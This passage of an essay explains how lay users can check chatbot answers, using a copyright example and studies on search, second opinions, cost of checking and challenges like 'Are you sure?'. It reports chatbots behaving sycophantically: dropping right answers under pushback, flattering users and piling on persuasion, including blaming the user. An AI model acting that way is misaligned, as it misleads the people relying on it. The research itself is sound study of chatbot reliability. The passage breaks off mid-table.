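To look up the law, she needs the right search terms. If she types "do I own a logo I paid for", she may find pages that repeat the popular half-truth, and pasting in the chatbot's answer makes that more likely. The most useful part of the reply is its legal term, "work made for hire". Searching for that together with "copyright office" should lead her to official pages, so even a wrong answer can give her the words she needs to correct it. She also needs to know that copyright in the United States is federal law, or she may end up reading about another country.

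Next she has to read the right part of the statute. Suppose she opens Title 17 at section 201, on ownership of copyright. Section 201(b) matches what the chatbot told her about works made for hire, so if she stops there she will believe she has verified the answer. She will look for the definition in section 101 only if she knows that statutes often give special meanings to ordinary-looking phrases, and often define them in a separate section.

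She could also misread Section 101. Part of the definition covers specially ordered or commissioned works, and she did commission the logo, so she has to read to the end and notice that two further conditions must both hold. Another part covers employees, and she may wrongly conclude that the designer was her employee because he was working for her.

Once she understands the conditions, she is better placed than a lawyer to apply them, because a lawyer would have to ask her whether she and the designer signed anything and where he worked.

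She can avoid most of this by using the Copyright Office's circular, which has a questionnaire that takes her through the conditions in order. The best source for a lay user is often one that a responsible body wrote for lay users. She can ask the chatbot to suggest one, as long as she then opens it, since links in Kim's experiment mainly helped the people who clicked on them. Sometimes the right source is on the same website as the chatbot. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an airline's chatbot gave misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the site.

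Searching helps less when the sources disagree. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six factual questions, each with four options. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. People could search the web, question the chatbot further or use any other tool, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Those who opened more ordinary web pages were not reliably more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong.

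The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, and found that web pages tend to conflict on these. They also took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question was which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. The answer is Colombia, but a list on Wikipedia ranked Venezuela higher, so someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer there would have thought it was right. Another answer is open to argument. The researchers counted France, in 2009, as the first country to recognize internet access as a basic human right. They treated the year 2000 as a wrong answer, although Estonia had given internet access a legal basis that year.

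Participants also seem to have stopped searching too soon, like someone who stops at section 201(b). Yazan and colleagues think many of them took a single page that agreed with the chatbot as enough proof.

Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate them as true. False news is hard to check this way because the search may turn up pages that repeat it. The definition of a work made for hire is easier to check, provided that the shop owner finds the official text.

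### Asking a second model

Asking another chatbot takes less than a minute and requires no legal vocabulary. Suppose two models each get 20 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and let s be the share of one model's errors that the other also makes. They are both wrong on 0.2s of the questions, and they disagree on 0.4(1 − s) of them. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is

P(wrong | agree) = 0.2s / (1 − 0.4(1 − s))

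| How the models' errors are related | s | How often they agree | Chance of error when they agree | Share of the first model's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 68% | 5.9% | 80% |
| Half in common | 50% | 80% | 12.5% | 50% |
| All in common | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

(Independent errors still coincide sometimes, which is why s is 20 percent in the top row and not zero.)

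Goldman makes the same point about human experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who agree with him add nothing to his opinion, because they would have agreed with him even if he had been wrong. In general, the value of a second opinion depends on the ratio

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

The odds that the first model's answer is right start at 4 to 1, and if the second model agrees, they are multiplied by this ratio. In the table, the ratio is 4 when the models' errors are independent, which raises the odds to 16 to 1. It is 1.75 when the models have half of their errors in common, which raises the odds to 7 to 1, and 1 when they have all of them in common, which leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

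Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but he argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion does seem to count for something in some cases, such as when she chose her guru carefully and her choice is evidence that he is reliable. It is harder to see how this would make agreement between chatbots useful to the shop owner, who learns only that a misconception is popular if two of them repeat it.

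Real models probably fall between the top and bottom rows, depending on the question. Models learn from much of the same text, and they may find the same pages when they search the web. Two apps may even run on the same model, so asking the second is not much different from asking the first again. While preparing their questions, Yazan and colleagues found that chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines tended to have trouble with the same ones.

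But the wrong answers sometimes differed. Asked which country has the most forest per person, chatbots sometimes named French Guiana, a French territory rather than a country, while search summaries tended to name Canada or Russia. When a question has many possible answers, two models that are both wrong will often contradict each other. If there are four options and the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong ones, two models that agree have only a 2 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 5.9 percent for a yes-or-no question. A popular misconception makes the models more likely to agree on the same wrong answer, and the logo question involves one. The shop owner would do better to ask each model which conditions must hold for her to own the copyright than to ask "Do I own it?", because the models could then disagree in more ways.

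When two models disagree, a person knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. If the models are equally good, each answer to a yes-or-no question is then equally likely to be right. She should look the matter up rather than pick whichever answer sounds better.

There is little evidence so far that people catch errors by consulting other AI tools. In Yazan's experiment, people who did so were more accurate overall, and the researchers suggest such tools as an alternative to web search. But the difference was statistically significant only when the first chatbot was right, so the second tool may mostly have reassured people who already had the right answer. The comparison was also between people who tended to use such tools and people who didn't, so the difference may reflect something else about them.

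An older experiment shows how an AI fact-checker can fail even when it catches most falsehoods. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT 3.5's verdict on each headline. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true and four false, and it was unsure about the other 13.

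People who saw ChatGPT's verdicts were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who saw none. Fact checks by humans widened the gap between the share of true headlines people believed and the share of false ones by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, perhaps because people took its uncertainty as mild support.

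Current models would make far fewer of these errors, so the averages are out of date. The finding about how people react to an unsure verdict may still hold, because that reaction depends on the reader. If the second chatbot answers that it isn't sure who owns the logo, the shop owner should take this as a reason to keep looking.

### Hearing both sides

A user can also ask the chatbot to argue the opposite side. The shop owner might ask it to make the strongest case that the designer owns the copyright. This puts her closer to the situation Goldman considered, where a novice hears two experts answer each other.

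It may help with omissions, which are the hardest errors to notice. The first reply left out two conditions because they weren't needed to argue that she owned the work. An argument for the designer would depend on them, and would probably mention that a commissioned work needs a signed agreement. She knows she never signed one. The dispute would then depend on whether a signed agreement exists, which she can answer without knowing the law of authorship. She would still have to confirm in the circular that the requirement is real, but she would know what to look for.

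When the argument for the other side contains nothing a person can check, she can only judge how well each side argues. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to seem more convincing than experts unless the experts are skilled debaters too, and a language model can argue fluently for almost anything. Hearing both sides could even harm someone who began with the right answer, by making a settled question look open.

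In the quiz where Claude argued for right or wrong answers, its arguments for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy a little more than its arguments for right ones raised it. If the two effects added up, people who heard both sides would score about 67 percent, slightly worse than the 70 percent they scored alone. The effects might not add up, because each side would also point out the other's errors, but this helps the right side only if the listener can tell that its objections are sound. Hearing both sides is therefore much more promising for questions with documents or facts the listener can inspect than for questions where she can only compare one explanation with another.

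### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88 percent of the statements in conversations where people seek information contain a claim worth checking. A check is worth making if

P(error) × P(check finds it) × loss > cost of the check

Suppose the shop owner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the reply is wrong. If it is wrong, reading the circular has an 80 percent chance of revealing the error, and acting on the reply would cost her $2,000. The check is then worth 0.10 × 0.80 × $2,000 = $160, which justifies half an hour of reading. If a wrong answer would cost her only $20, the same check is worth $1.60, and she should skip it.

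A lawyer would find nearly every such error, so the lawyer's opinion is worth about $200 to her, and she should not buy it for $300. If she is selling the business and could lose $20,000, the opinion is worth about $2,000, and paying $300 for it makes sense.

One check also reduces the value of the next. If the circular reveals no problem, the chance of an error falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent (0.02/0.92). A lawyer's opinion is then worth about $43 when $2,000 is at stake and about $430 when $20,000 is. Paying for a lawyer can therefore make sense when the stakes are high, even after a careful search has found nothing wrong.

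These calculations assume that a check never leads her to reject a right answer, but Aslett's and DeVerna's results show that checks can mislead. If the check wrongly discredited 5 percent of right answers and each mistake cost her $500, the value of the check would fall by 0.90 × 0.05 × $500, or $22.50, to $137.50.

A second chatbot that exposes half of the first one's errors would be worth up to $100 by the same formula. It finds fewer errors than the circular, but it makes a good first check because it takes only a minute. When the stakes are high, it would be a mistake to treat agreement between the two chatbots as conclusive.

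Overconfidence makes a check look less valuable than it is. If the reply leaves someone 99 percent sure when she should be 90 percent sure, a check worth $160 seems to be worth only $16.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organizations provide. It suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make the answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

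An explanation doesn't seem to help a non-expert check a legal answer. Explaining why the shop owner owns the logo only adds statements about copyright, each as hard for her to check as the answer itself. But for puzzles like the one about the shop sign, an explanation can make the answer easier to confirm than to work out.

### Whether people check

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being skeptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. A user may suspect an error without checking, or check and miss it. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined skepticism. They found no good evidence on whether people check an organization's chatbot less than they check other sources.

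Yazan and colleagues recorded whether participants checked answers, and found that checking depended far more on the person than on the question. Of their 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. DeVerna's participants divided similarly when they could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts, with about half looking at nearly all of them and the other half at only a few.

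People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open web pages and more likely to check by asking the experiment's own chatbot, which had given them the answer. Whether that answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere. Which answers people check matters more than how many they check, because a person who checks half of her answers at random will check only about half of the wrong ones. With the same effort, she could check many more of the wrong ones if she had some way to pick out the doubtful answers.

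When people thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they opened web pages more often and were less likely to accept its answer. Their doubt helped when the answer was wrong but hurt when it was right. People who felt more familiar with the topic were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

People who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were no more likely to check, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They may read what they find more critically. The study can't show this directly because it recorded which pages people opened but not how they read them.

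The true rate of checking is probably lower than Yazan's figures. Many people dropped out when they learned that they had to install the browser extension. The researchers also excluded anyone who copied all six of the chatbot's answers and finished in under five minutes, judging that they had made no real effort. This removed some of the people who rely on chatbots most, though the rule would be reasonable in most surveys. Every page also had a search button, which encouraged checking in a way that an ordinary chat window may not.

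In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded every click, scroll and keystroke that 77 people made while working with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants, recruited at two universities, ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice.

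Participants could have caught many of these errors without special knowledge. They had the article on the screen beside the chatbot and could use a search engine to check the travel details. But the researchers limited each task to 15 minutes so that people would need the model's help, and every check used up some of that scarce time.

Five patterns of behavior were associated with how many errors people let through. In the travel task, people who kept more errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. People who caught more errors also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot, and one reported having "a rough outline in my mind" by then. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items on their own, while others went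 back to it for each item. When they edited the article summary, they changed specific passages, while others scrolled roughly through the page and pasted long blocks of text.

These are correlations from a small group, and some of them come from only a handful of participants. People who knew more or cared more about the task may have both worked more carefully and caught more errors, so copying their habits might not bring the same benefit. The idea that thinking first helps does fit the radiology and flight simulator results, where people who saw an aid's answer before forming their own view often failed to use the information in front of them.

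Nine participants in the ranking task showed a fifth pattern, hesitation. They paused for a long time, went to the chat window, and typed and deleted text as they worked out what to ask, then accepted the wrong ranking. Their doubts were justified, but they raised them with the chatbot that had made the error, which the researchers had instructed to defend its answer.

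## What happens when the user argues with the model

The shop owner could also ask the chatbot "Are you sure?" after its reply about her logo. This takes a second and requires no knowledge of copyright. The model may then correct a mistake, repeat it with new arguments, or abandon an answer that was right.

A user who doesn't know the law can't tell whether a changed answer is a correction or a new mistake. But if models change wrong answers more often than right ones, the change is some evidence that the first answer was wrong.

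### Why training encourages models to give way

Dropping a right answer merely because the user objected is a form of sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested. According to *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026), the assistants admitted to mistakes they had not made when users pushed back. Human raters, and the automated scoring models that stand in for them during training, sometimes rated an agreeable wrong answer above a correct one. Also in 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that ten models changed an average of 46 percent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026).

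Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, and it can also teach the model to give way when a user objects. Suppose a rater compares two replies to an objection, one that repeats the original answer and one that apologizes and offers a different answer. Suppose raters know the right answer in 40 percent of such conversations and choose the apology whenever they don't. Raters then choose the apology every time if the original answer was wrong, and 60 percent of the time if it was right. Training therefore favors giving way in both cases, and most strongly on subjects that raters don't know.

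Giving way is sometimes reasonable. An objection from a copyright lawyer is good evidence of an error, and the model usually can't tell whether the user is a lawyer or a shop owner. If most people who objected were right, a model that yielded to them would become more accurate. But the shop owner's "Are you sure?" contains no information about copyright. If the model retracts its answer only because she asked, she may take the retraction as a second opinion when it only reflects her own doubt.

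### What a retraction is worth

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20 percent of the time, and when challenged it retracts 70 percent of its wrong answers and 40 percent of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a retracted answer was wrong is

P(wrong | retracts) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.30

Out of 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, the model retracts 14 wrong ones and 32 right ones when the user questions it, so a retracted answer has about a 30 percent chance of being wrong (14/46). It keeps 6 wrong answers and 48 right ones, so an answer it keeps has an 11 percent chance of being wrong (6/54). If it retracted 70 percent of its right answers, as it does with its wrong ones, a retracted answer would have a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the same as before the user questioned it.

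Even in the more favorable case, a retracted answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. If the question has only two possible answers, a user who always accepts the model's last word ends up with 62 right answers out of 100 (48 + 14), when she would have had 80 by not asking. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, then challenging it and accepting the result improves accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below

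c / (c + k)

Here that is 0.7/1.1, or 64 percent. The better the model, the more right answers a challenge puts at risk.

The retraction is still a good reason to check. It raises the chance of error from 20 to 30 percent, which makes looking up the law 50 percent more valuable.

### Measured rates

Saadat and Nemzer, of the technology company TELUS Digital, measured these rates on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They challenged each model's first answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, with "You are wrong!", then marked the replies by hand.

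The last column of the table applies the measured rates to a model that is wrong 20 percent of the time. It gives a range because Saadat and Nemzer counted changes from wrong to right, but not changes from one wrong answer to another. The lower figure applies if there were no such changes, and the higher figure applies if the model changed every wrong answer.

| Model and challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Chance that the first answer was wrong, if the model changes it |
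|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, "Are you sure?" | 1% | 23% | 83–95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, "You are wrong!" | 8% | 35% | 52–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Are you sure?" | 7% | 14% | 35–78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "You are wrong!" | 71% | 16% | 5–26% |
| GPT-5.2, "Are you sure?" | 54% | 9% | 4–32% |
| GPT-5.2, "You are wrong!" | 23% | 16% | 15–53% |
| Llama 4 Scout, "Are you sure?" | 8% | 9% | 22–75% |
| Llama 4 Scout, "You are wrong!" | 19% | 14% | 16–57% |

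When Gemini 3 Pro changed its answer after being asked "Are you sure?", its first answer had probably been wrong, although this is based on only nine changes. Asking GPT-5.2 the same question was nearly useless for detecting errors. When it changed its answer, the chance that its first answer had been wrong rose from 20 to 32 percent at best and fell to 4 percent at worst, which would make a change a sign that the first answer had been right.

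Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also reacted to the two challenges in opposite ways. Claude kept nearly all of its right answers after "Are you sure?" but lost most of them after "You are wrong!", while GPT-5.2 lost more than twice as many after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong!" A user can't guess which challenge her chatbot handles better, and the next version may behave differently.

How often a model backs down also depends on the kind of question. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on questions about health, law, finance and other subjects, and found that GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in only 0.8 percent of replies. The two results are hard to compare because Alnasser's category excludes claims that a model softened or replaced. But the difference is so large that a retraction rate measured on math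 puzzles can't be assumed to apply to questions about copyright.

Lee's experiments suggest one reason for such differences. He asked small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models had to respond within a fixed number of tokens, which are fragments of words. With 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 percent of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent and abandoned 14 percent, so the challenge raised its accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. The higher limit gave the model room to work through the question again before answering.

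Uncertainty explains only some of the abandoned answers. Qwen3-4B also gave up 11 percent of the right answers to which it had initially assigned at least 90 percent probability. Instructing it not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect, though Lee tested this only with short replies.

### Apologies and new arguments

A lay user may not be able to tell whether the model has retracted its answer. In Lee's tests, another small model, OLMo-2 7B, began most of its replies by conceding to the user but usually kept its answer when that answer was right.

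Alnasser and colleagues found the same mismatch between tone and content on a larger scale. They collected 32,340 replies to challenges and had a language model label them, after comparing a sample of its labels with a human annotator's. The replies validated the user in some way 85 percent of the time, but 65 percent kept the original claim unchanged. A third contained an explicit apology, and 59 percent of those kept the claim, compared with 68 percent of replies without an apology. "You're right, I apologize" is therefore poor evidence that the answer has changed, and the shop owner would have to read the rest of the reply to check whether the model still gives the same answer about who owns the logo.

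About 96 percent of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so the models were usually right to keep their claims. The study provides little evidence of how often models defend errors.

A study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group comes closer. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues followed 72 of them as they used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, apparently because the 72 are those who tried to validate the output.)

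Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that when the consultants asked for clarification or questioned the analysis, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support its conclusion. If they pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change the conclusion. It answered further questions with a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and appeals to partnership. In one reply it apologized for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing financial data.

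This shows how a chatbot can respond to a user's checking with more persuasion, but not how often GPT-4 defended a wrong answer. Stephen Downes doubts that the task had a correct answer and points out that the model dated from 2023. If there was no clear error, some of what the researchers call "persuasion bombing" may have been a reasonable defense of a reasonable recommendation.

The consultants often asked the model to justify its answers, and a justification is a natural reply to that, so the finding may not contradict the evidence of sycophancy. In Alnasser's study, too, models kept their recommendations about 9 percentage points more often than average when the user attacked the evidence for them. A model is more likely to change its answer when told "You are wrong!" than when asked "What is that based on?", which invites more argument for the same answer. This is an inference across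 quite different studies, but it would explain how the same model can give in to some objections and hold firm against others.

The shop owner could mistake a repeated answer for the result of a second examination. In the invented example, the chance of error fell from 20 to 11 percent when the model kept its answer, because the model tends to keep right answers more often than wrong ones. Five new paragraphs on why she owns the logo shouldn't lower that chance any further unless she can check something in them.

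### Repeated pressure

A user who dislikes an answer may keep objecting until the model gives in. Suppose each challenge independently has a 40 percent chance of making the model retract a right answer and a 70 percent chance of making it retract a wrong one. After up to five challenges, the model will have retracted 92 percent of its right answers and nearly all of its wrong ones. An answer it retracts then has a 21 percent chance of being wrong, barely more than the original 20 percent, so the user's persistence has made the retraction almost useless as evidence of an error.

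(An answer that survived all five challenges would be very likely right on these assumptions. Real replies aren't independent, however, and a model that has defended an error once may well go on defending it.)

Models become less accurate under sustained pressure. Tan, Chen and Lee (2025) report in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* that GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of difficult knowledge questions was 27 percent after repeated misleading arguments.

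In a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*, Jordan Rodriguez, Zachary Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether language models would accept false statements if they were repeated. They wrote 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated some of them as many as 50 times. According to Financial Express, GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, but after 50 repetitions it accepted 18. In 34 of 100 sequences it rejected a statement, accepted it and then rejected it again, so a user who stopped while it was accepting the statement would have left with the wrong answer.

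The seven models affirmed false statements under repetition at rates ranging from 0.08 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3 percent for GPT-3.5. *Study*, a University of Arizona news item by Kelley, adds that all seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. It also describes DeepSeek-R1 as the most persuadable in a separate test with increasingly argumentative prompts, but mostly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic replies.

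All seven models are old: GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. The better ones had nearly stopped accepting repeated falsehoods by then, so the GPT-3.5 figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. The result on obscure topics is more relevant to lay users, who will find errors there hardest to notice.

Lay users may also direct much of their pushback at right answers, especially ones that contradict a popular misconception. If the chatbot had correctly told the shop owner that the designer owned the logo, she might well have replied, "But I paid for it!"

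### Ways of asking

"Are you sure?" is the most studied challenge and takes no knowledge of the subject to ask, but the table shows how unreliable it is. More forceful wording doesn't seem to help. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to demands for an immediate correction, and the more aggressive ones made a model give in more often. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, replacing "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong!" led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to correct one more wrong answer and abandon 84 more right ones.

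Asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100 may work no better. Saadat and Nemzer scored each model by adding its stated confidence for every right answer and subtracting it for every wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13,795 points, which they took as a sign of good calibration. But Gemini had 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would have scored 13,800 by giving a rating of 100 every time. It probably did so almost every time, in which case its ratings would not help a user decide which answers to doubt. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than they could have by always giving the same number, so their ratings did contain some information about which answers were right.

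#### Naming another answer

Instead of asking an open question, the shop owner could object, "Doesn't the designer own it?" Gupta and colleagues tested three small open models with objections that named an alternative answer and otherwise similar objections that didn't. The models adopted an answer 14 to 49 percentage points more often when the objection named it, depending on the model and the task. The named answers included both right and wrong ones.

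Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, uses short factual questions to separate the two parts of an objection more clearly. Of 81 wrong answers that the small model Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again, asking up to three more times corrected two. Supplying the right answer corrected 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording. But supplying plausible wrong answers also turned many of the model's right answers into wrong ones.

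This is the most effective way to correct a model, but it requires knowledge that the lay user lacks. She can guess that the designer might be the owner, since there are only two candidates, but she can't tell from the model's agreement whether she guessed right. If the model accepted such suggestions 90 percent of the time when they were right and 80 percent when they were wrong, its agreement would raise the chance that its first answer was wrong only from 20 to 22 percent.

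Tran's results also seem to conflict with Lee's, in which Qwen3-4B corrected 43 percent of its errors when challenged without being given an answer. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Lee's questions listed the right answer among four options, and the model could work out many of them by reasoning longer. Tran asked for facts, which longer reasoning can't supply if the model lacks them, and told the models to answer briefly.

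On the logo question, a model might find the legal definition on a second attempt, but only if it has learned that definition and not just the popular rule.

#### Starting again with neutral wording

A new conversation removes the earlier argument and any pressure to agree with it. In the *Scientific Reports* study, researchers showed each model, in a new conversation, replies in which it had affirmed a false statement. Four of the seven models corrected every reply they were shown. But when Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B his 81 persistent errors in a new conversation, it corrected none.

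Repetition had led the models in the first study to accept statements that they mostly rejected at first, so starting a new chat removed the cause. But Qwen's errors were there from its first answer, and a new chat gave it no new information. The same applies to the wrong reply about the logo if it was the chatbot's first answer to the shop owner. Starting a new chat is more useful late in a long conversation. Geng (2026), writing on AIhub, reports that models' answers can drift as an ordinary conversation gets longer, even when no one is trying to change them.

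Neutral wording matters because a model may build on a mistake in the question. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers added a false detail, such as the wrong person or date, to questions about real news events. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88 percent on ordinary questions to 19 percent on these, and Grok 4's fell from 96 to 70. In another example, a user asked ChatGPT about a scene in *Good Will Hunting* that mentions Hitler, and the chatbot described it even though no such scene exists. According to QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026), models may keep repeating such inventions even after the user challenges them with facts.

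"Why do I own the logo I paid for?" contains the same kind of mistake. The shop owner could instead write that a designer made a logo for a shop in the United States, and ask who owns the copyright and what that depends on. If she doesn't mention that the shop is hers, the question won't show which answer she wants. She can rephrase the question this way without legal knowledge, but she needs some to describe the situation completely. She may leave out that nobody signed anything, or that the designer worked from his own studio, because she doesn't know that either fact matters. Asking what the answer depends on may show her that they do, though none of these experiments tested this.

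#### Letting the model decline

She can also add that the model may say it doesn't know. Tran offered Qwen2.5-7B this option on answers that had survived one repetition. It declined on 94 percent of those that had stayed wrong and 62 percent of those that had stayed right. If 20 percent of such answers are wrong, the chance of error when the model answers anyway falls to about 4 percent:

(0.2 × 0.06) / (0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.38) = 0.04

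This is more useful than most retractions to someone who doesn't know the subject, but the model would decline to answer about two thirds of the time, and she would then have to look elsewhere. The figures also come from one small model answering short factual questions, so the effect could be much weaker in a current chatbot.

#### Asking for the exact provision

Finally, the shop owner can ask which section of the law defines "work made for hire" and what the definition requires. The reply may give her something to look up outside the chat, so she doesn't have to judge the answer by whether the model sticks to it. The request is a poor test of the model's confidence, though. In Alnasser's study, challenging the evidence for a claim made the models stick to it more firmly, and only 12 percent of all replies named a source.

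If she asks only for the law that supports the answer, the model may cite section 201(b), which seems to confirm it. She has to ask for the definition instead. She doesn't need to know which phrase has one, because she can ask, "Which words in your answer have a legal definition, and where is it?" No experiment described here has measured how well this works for lay users.

Once the shop owner has the official text, she can paste it into the conversation. Tran tried something similar by giving models a single sentence that a search program had retrieved. A sentence that contained the answer corrected 67 to 76 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's persistent errors. A sentence that didn't contain it corrected few errors in any of the four models he tested, and in the worst case it made a model abandon 70 percent of its right answers. The shop owner should therefore paste the whole definition from section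 101, because section 201(b) on its own could lead a chatbot to abandon the right answer.

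## Lay users who ask for legal and medical advice

A mistake about the logo could cost the shop owner money. Other people ask chatbots how to fight an eviction, how to apply for residency or whether to stop taking a drug. If the answer is wrong, they can lose their home, their right to stay in a country or their health.

### Willingness to act on legal advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) tested how 288 people in the UK responded to legal advice from a language model and from lawyers. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modeled on posts in an online forum, and had both GPT-4o and UK lawyers answer each one in a paragraph. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers by the model and nine by lawyers. After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident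 acting on it.

| Experiment | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on the model's advice in both experiments, though the gap was smaller in the second. When they knew who had written each answer, there was no reliable difference. The gaps are small, and it is at least as notable that people gave an average of about 7 out of 9 to one-paragraph answers on subjects they knew little about.

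These ratings measure willingness to act on advice, not the ability to detect errors in it. Nobody graded the advice for accuracy, so people who preferred the model's version may have been right to prefer it. Participants were also considering someone else's legal problems and did not have to act on the advice.

In the third experiment, 110 other people rated how likely each text was to come from a lawyer or a model. Given a random pair with one text from each, they would have ranked the lawyer's text as more likely to be by a lawyer 59 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent (a d' of about 0.3). But recognizing a chatbot's writing is a different skill from recognizing its mistakes.

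The model's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so greater length can't explain the preference. The model's answers were also harder to read by a standard index, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They add that lawyers tend to hedge because they have a reputation and a license to protect, while models often sound overconfident.

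Two of the printed examples show what a reader would have had to notice. In one, a man's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model accepted that name and said that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which prohibits breaking an order that applies to a particular road. In the other, a council had refused permission for a metal fence, and the model advised complying. The lawyer answered that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain height limits, with exceptions for places such as conservation areas.

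If the lawyers are right, the model adopted the user's mistake in the first case and left out the main rule in the second. Neither answer contains anything that would make a lay reader suspicious.

### How often legal answers are wrong

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that models hallucinated at least 58 percent of the time when asked specific questions about federal court cases. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering did better. Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that these tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies.

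*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports more recent results from a test of 305 multiple-choice questions. The best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2) each got more than 85 percent right. A second group scored between 75 and 80 percent, and the weakest got just over two thirds right. Average accuracy across the models was about 80 percent in labor, tax and civil law, but 71 percent in procedural and administrative law. Procedure includes how and when to file, which people without a lawyer have to handle themselves.

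Models can also be wrong about law that has changed. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI in early 2026 on 60 disputes under Indian contract law, adapted from established cases by removing names and other identifying details. Each system had to give a verdict and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of all 60 cases in which each system gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10, and its accuracy on ten cases that depended on recent changes to the law.

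| System | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | Right on the ten cases about changed law |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 6.7% | 70% |
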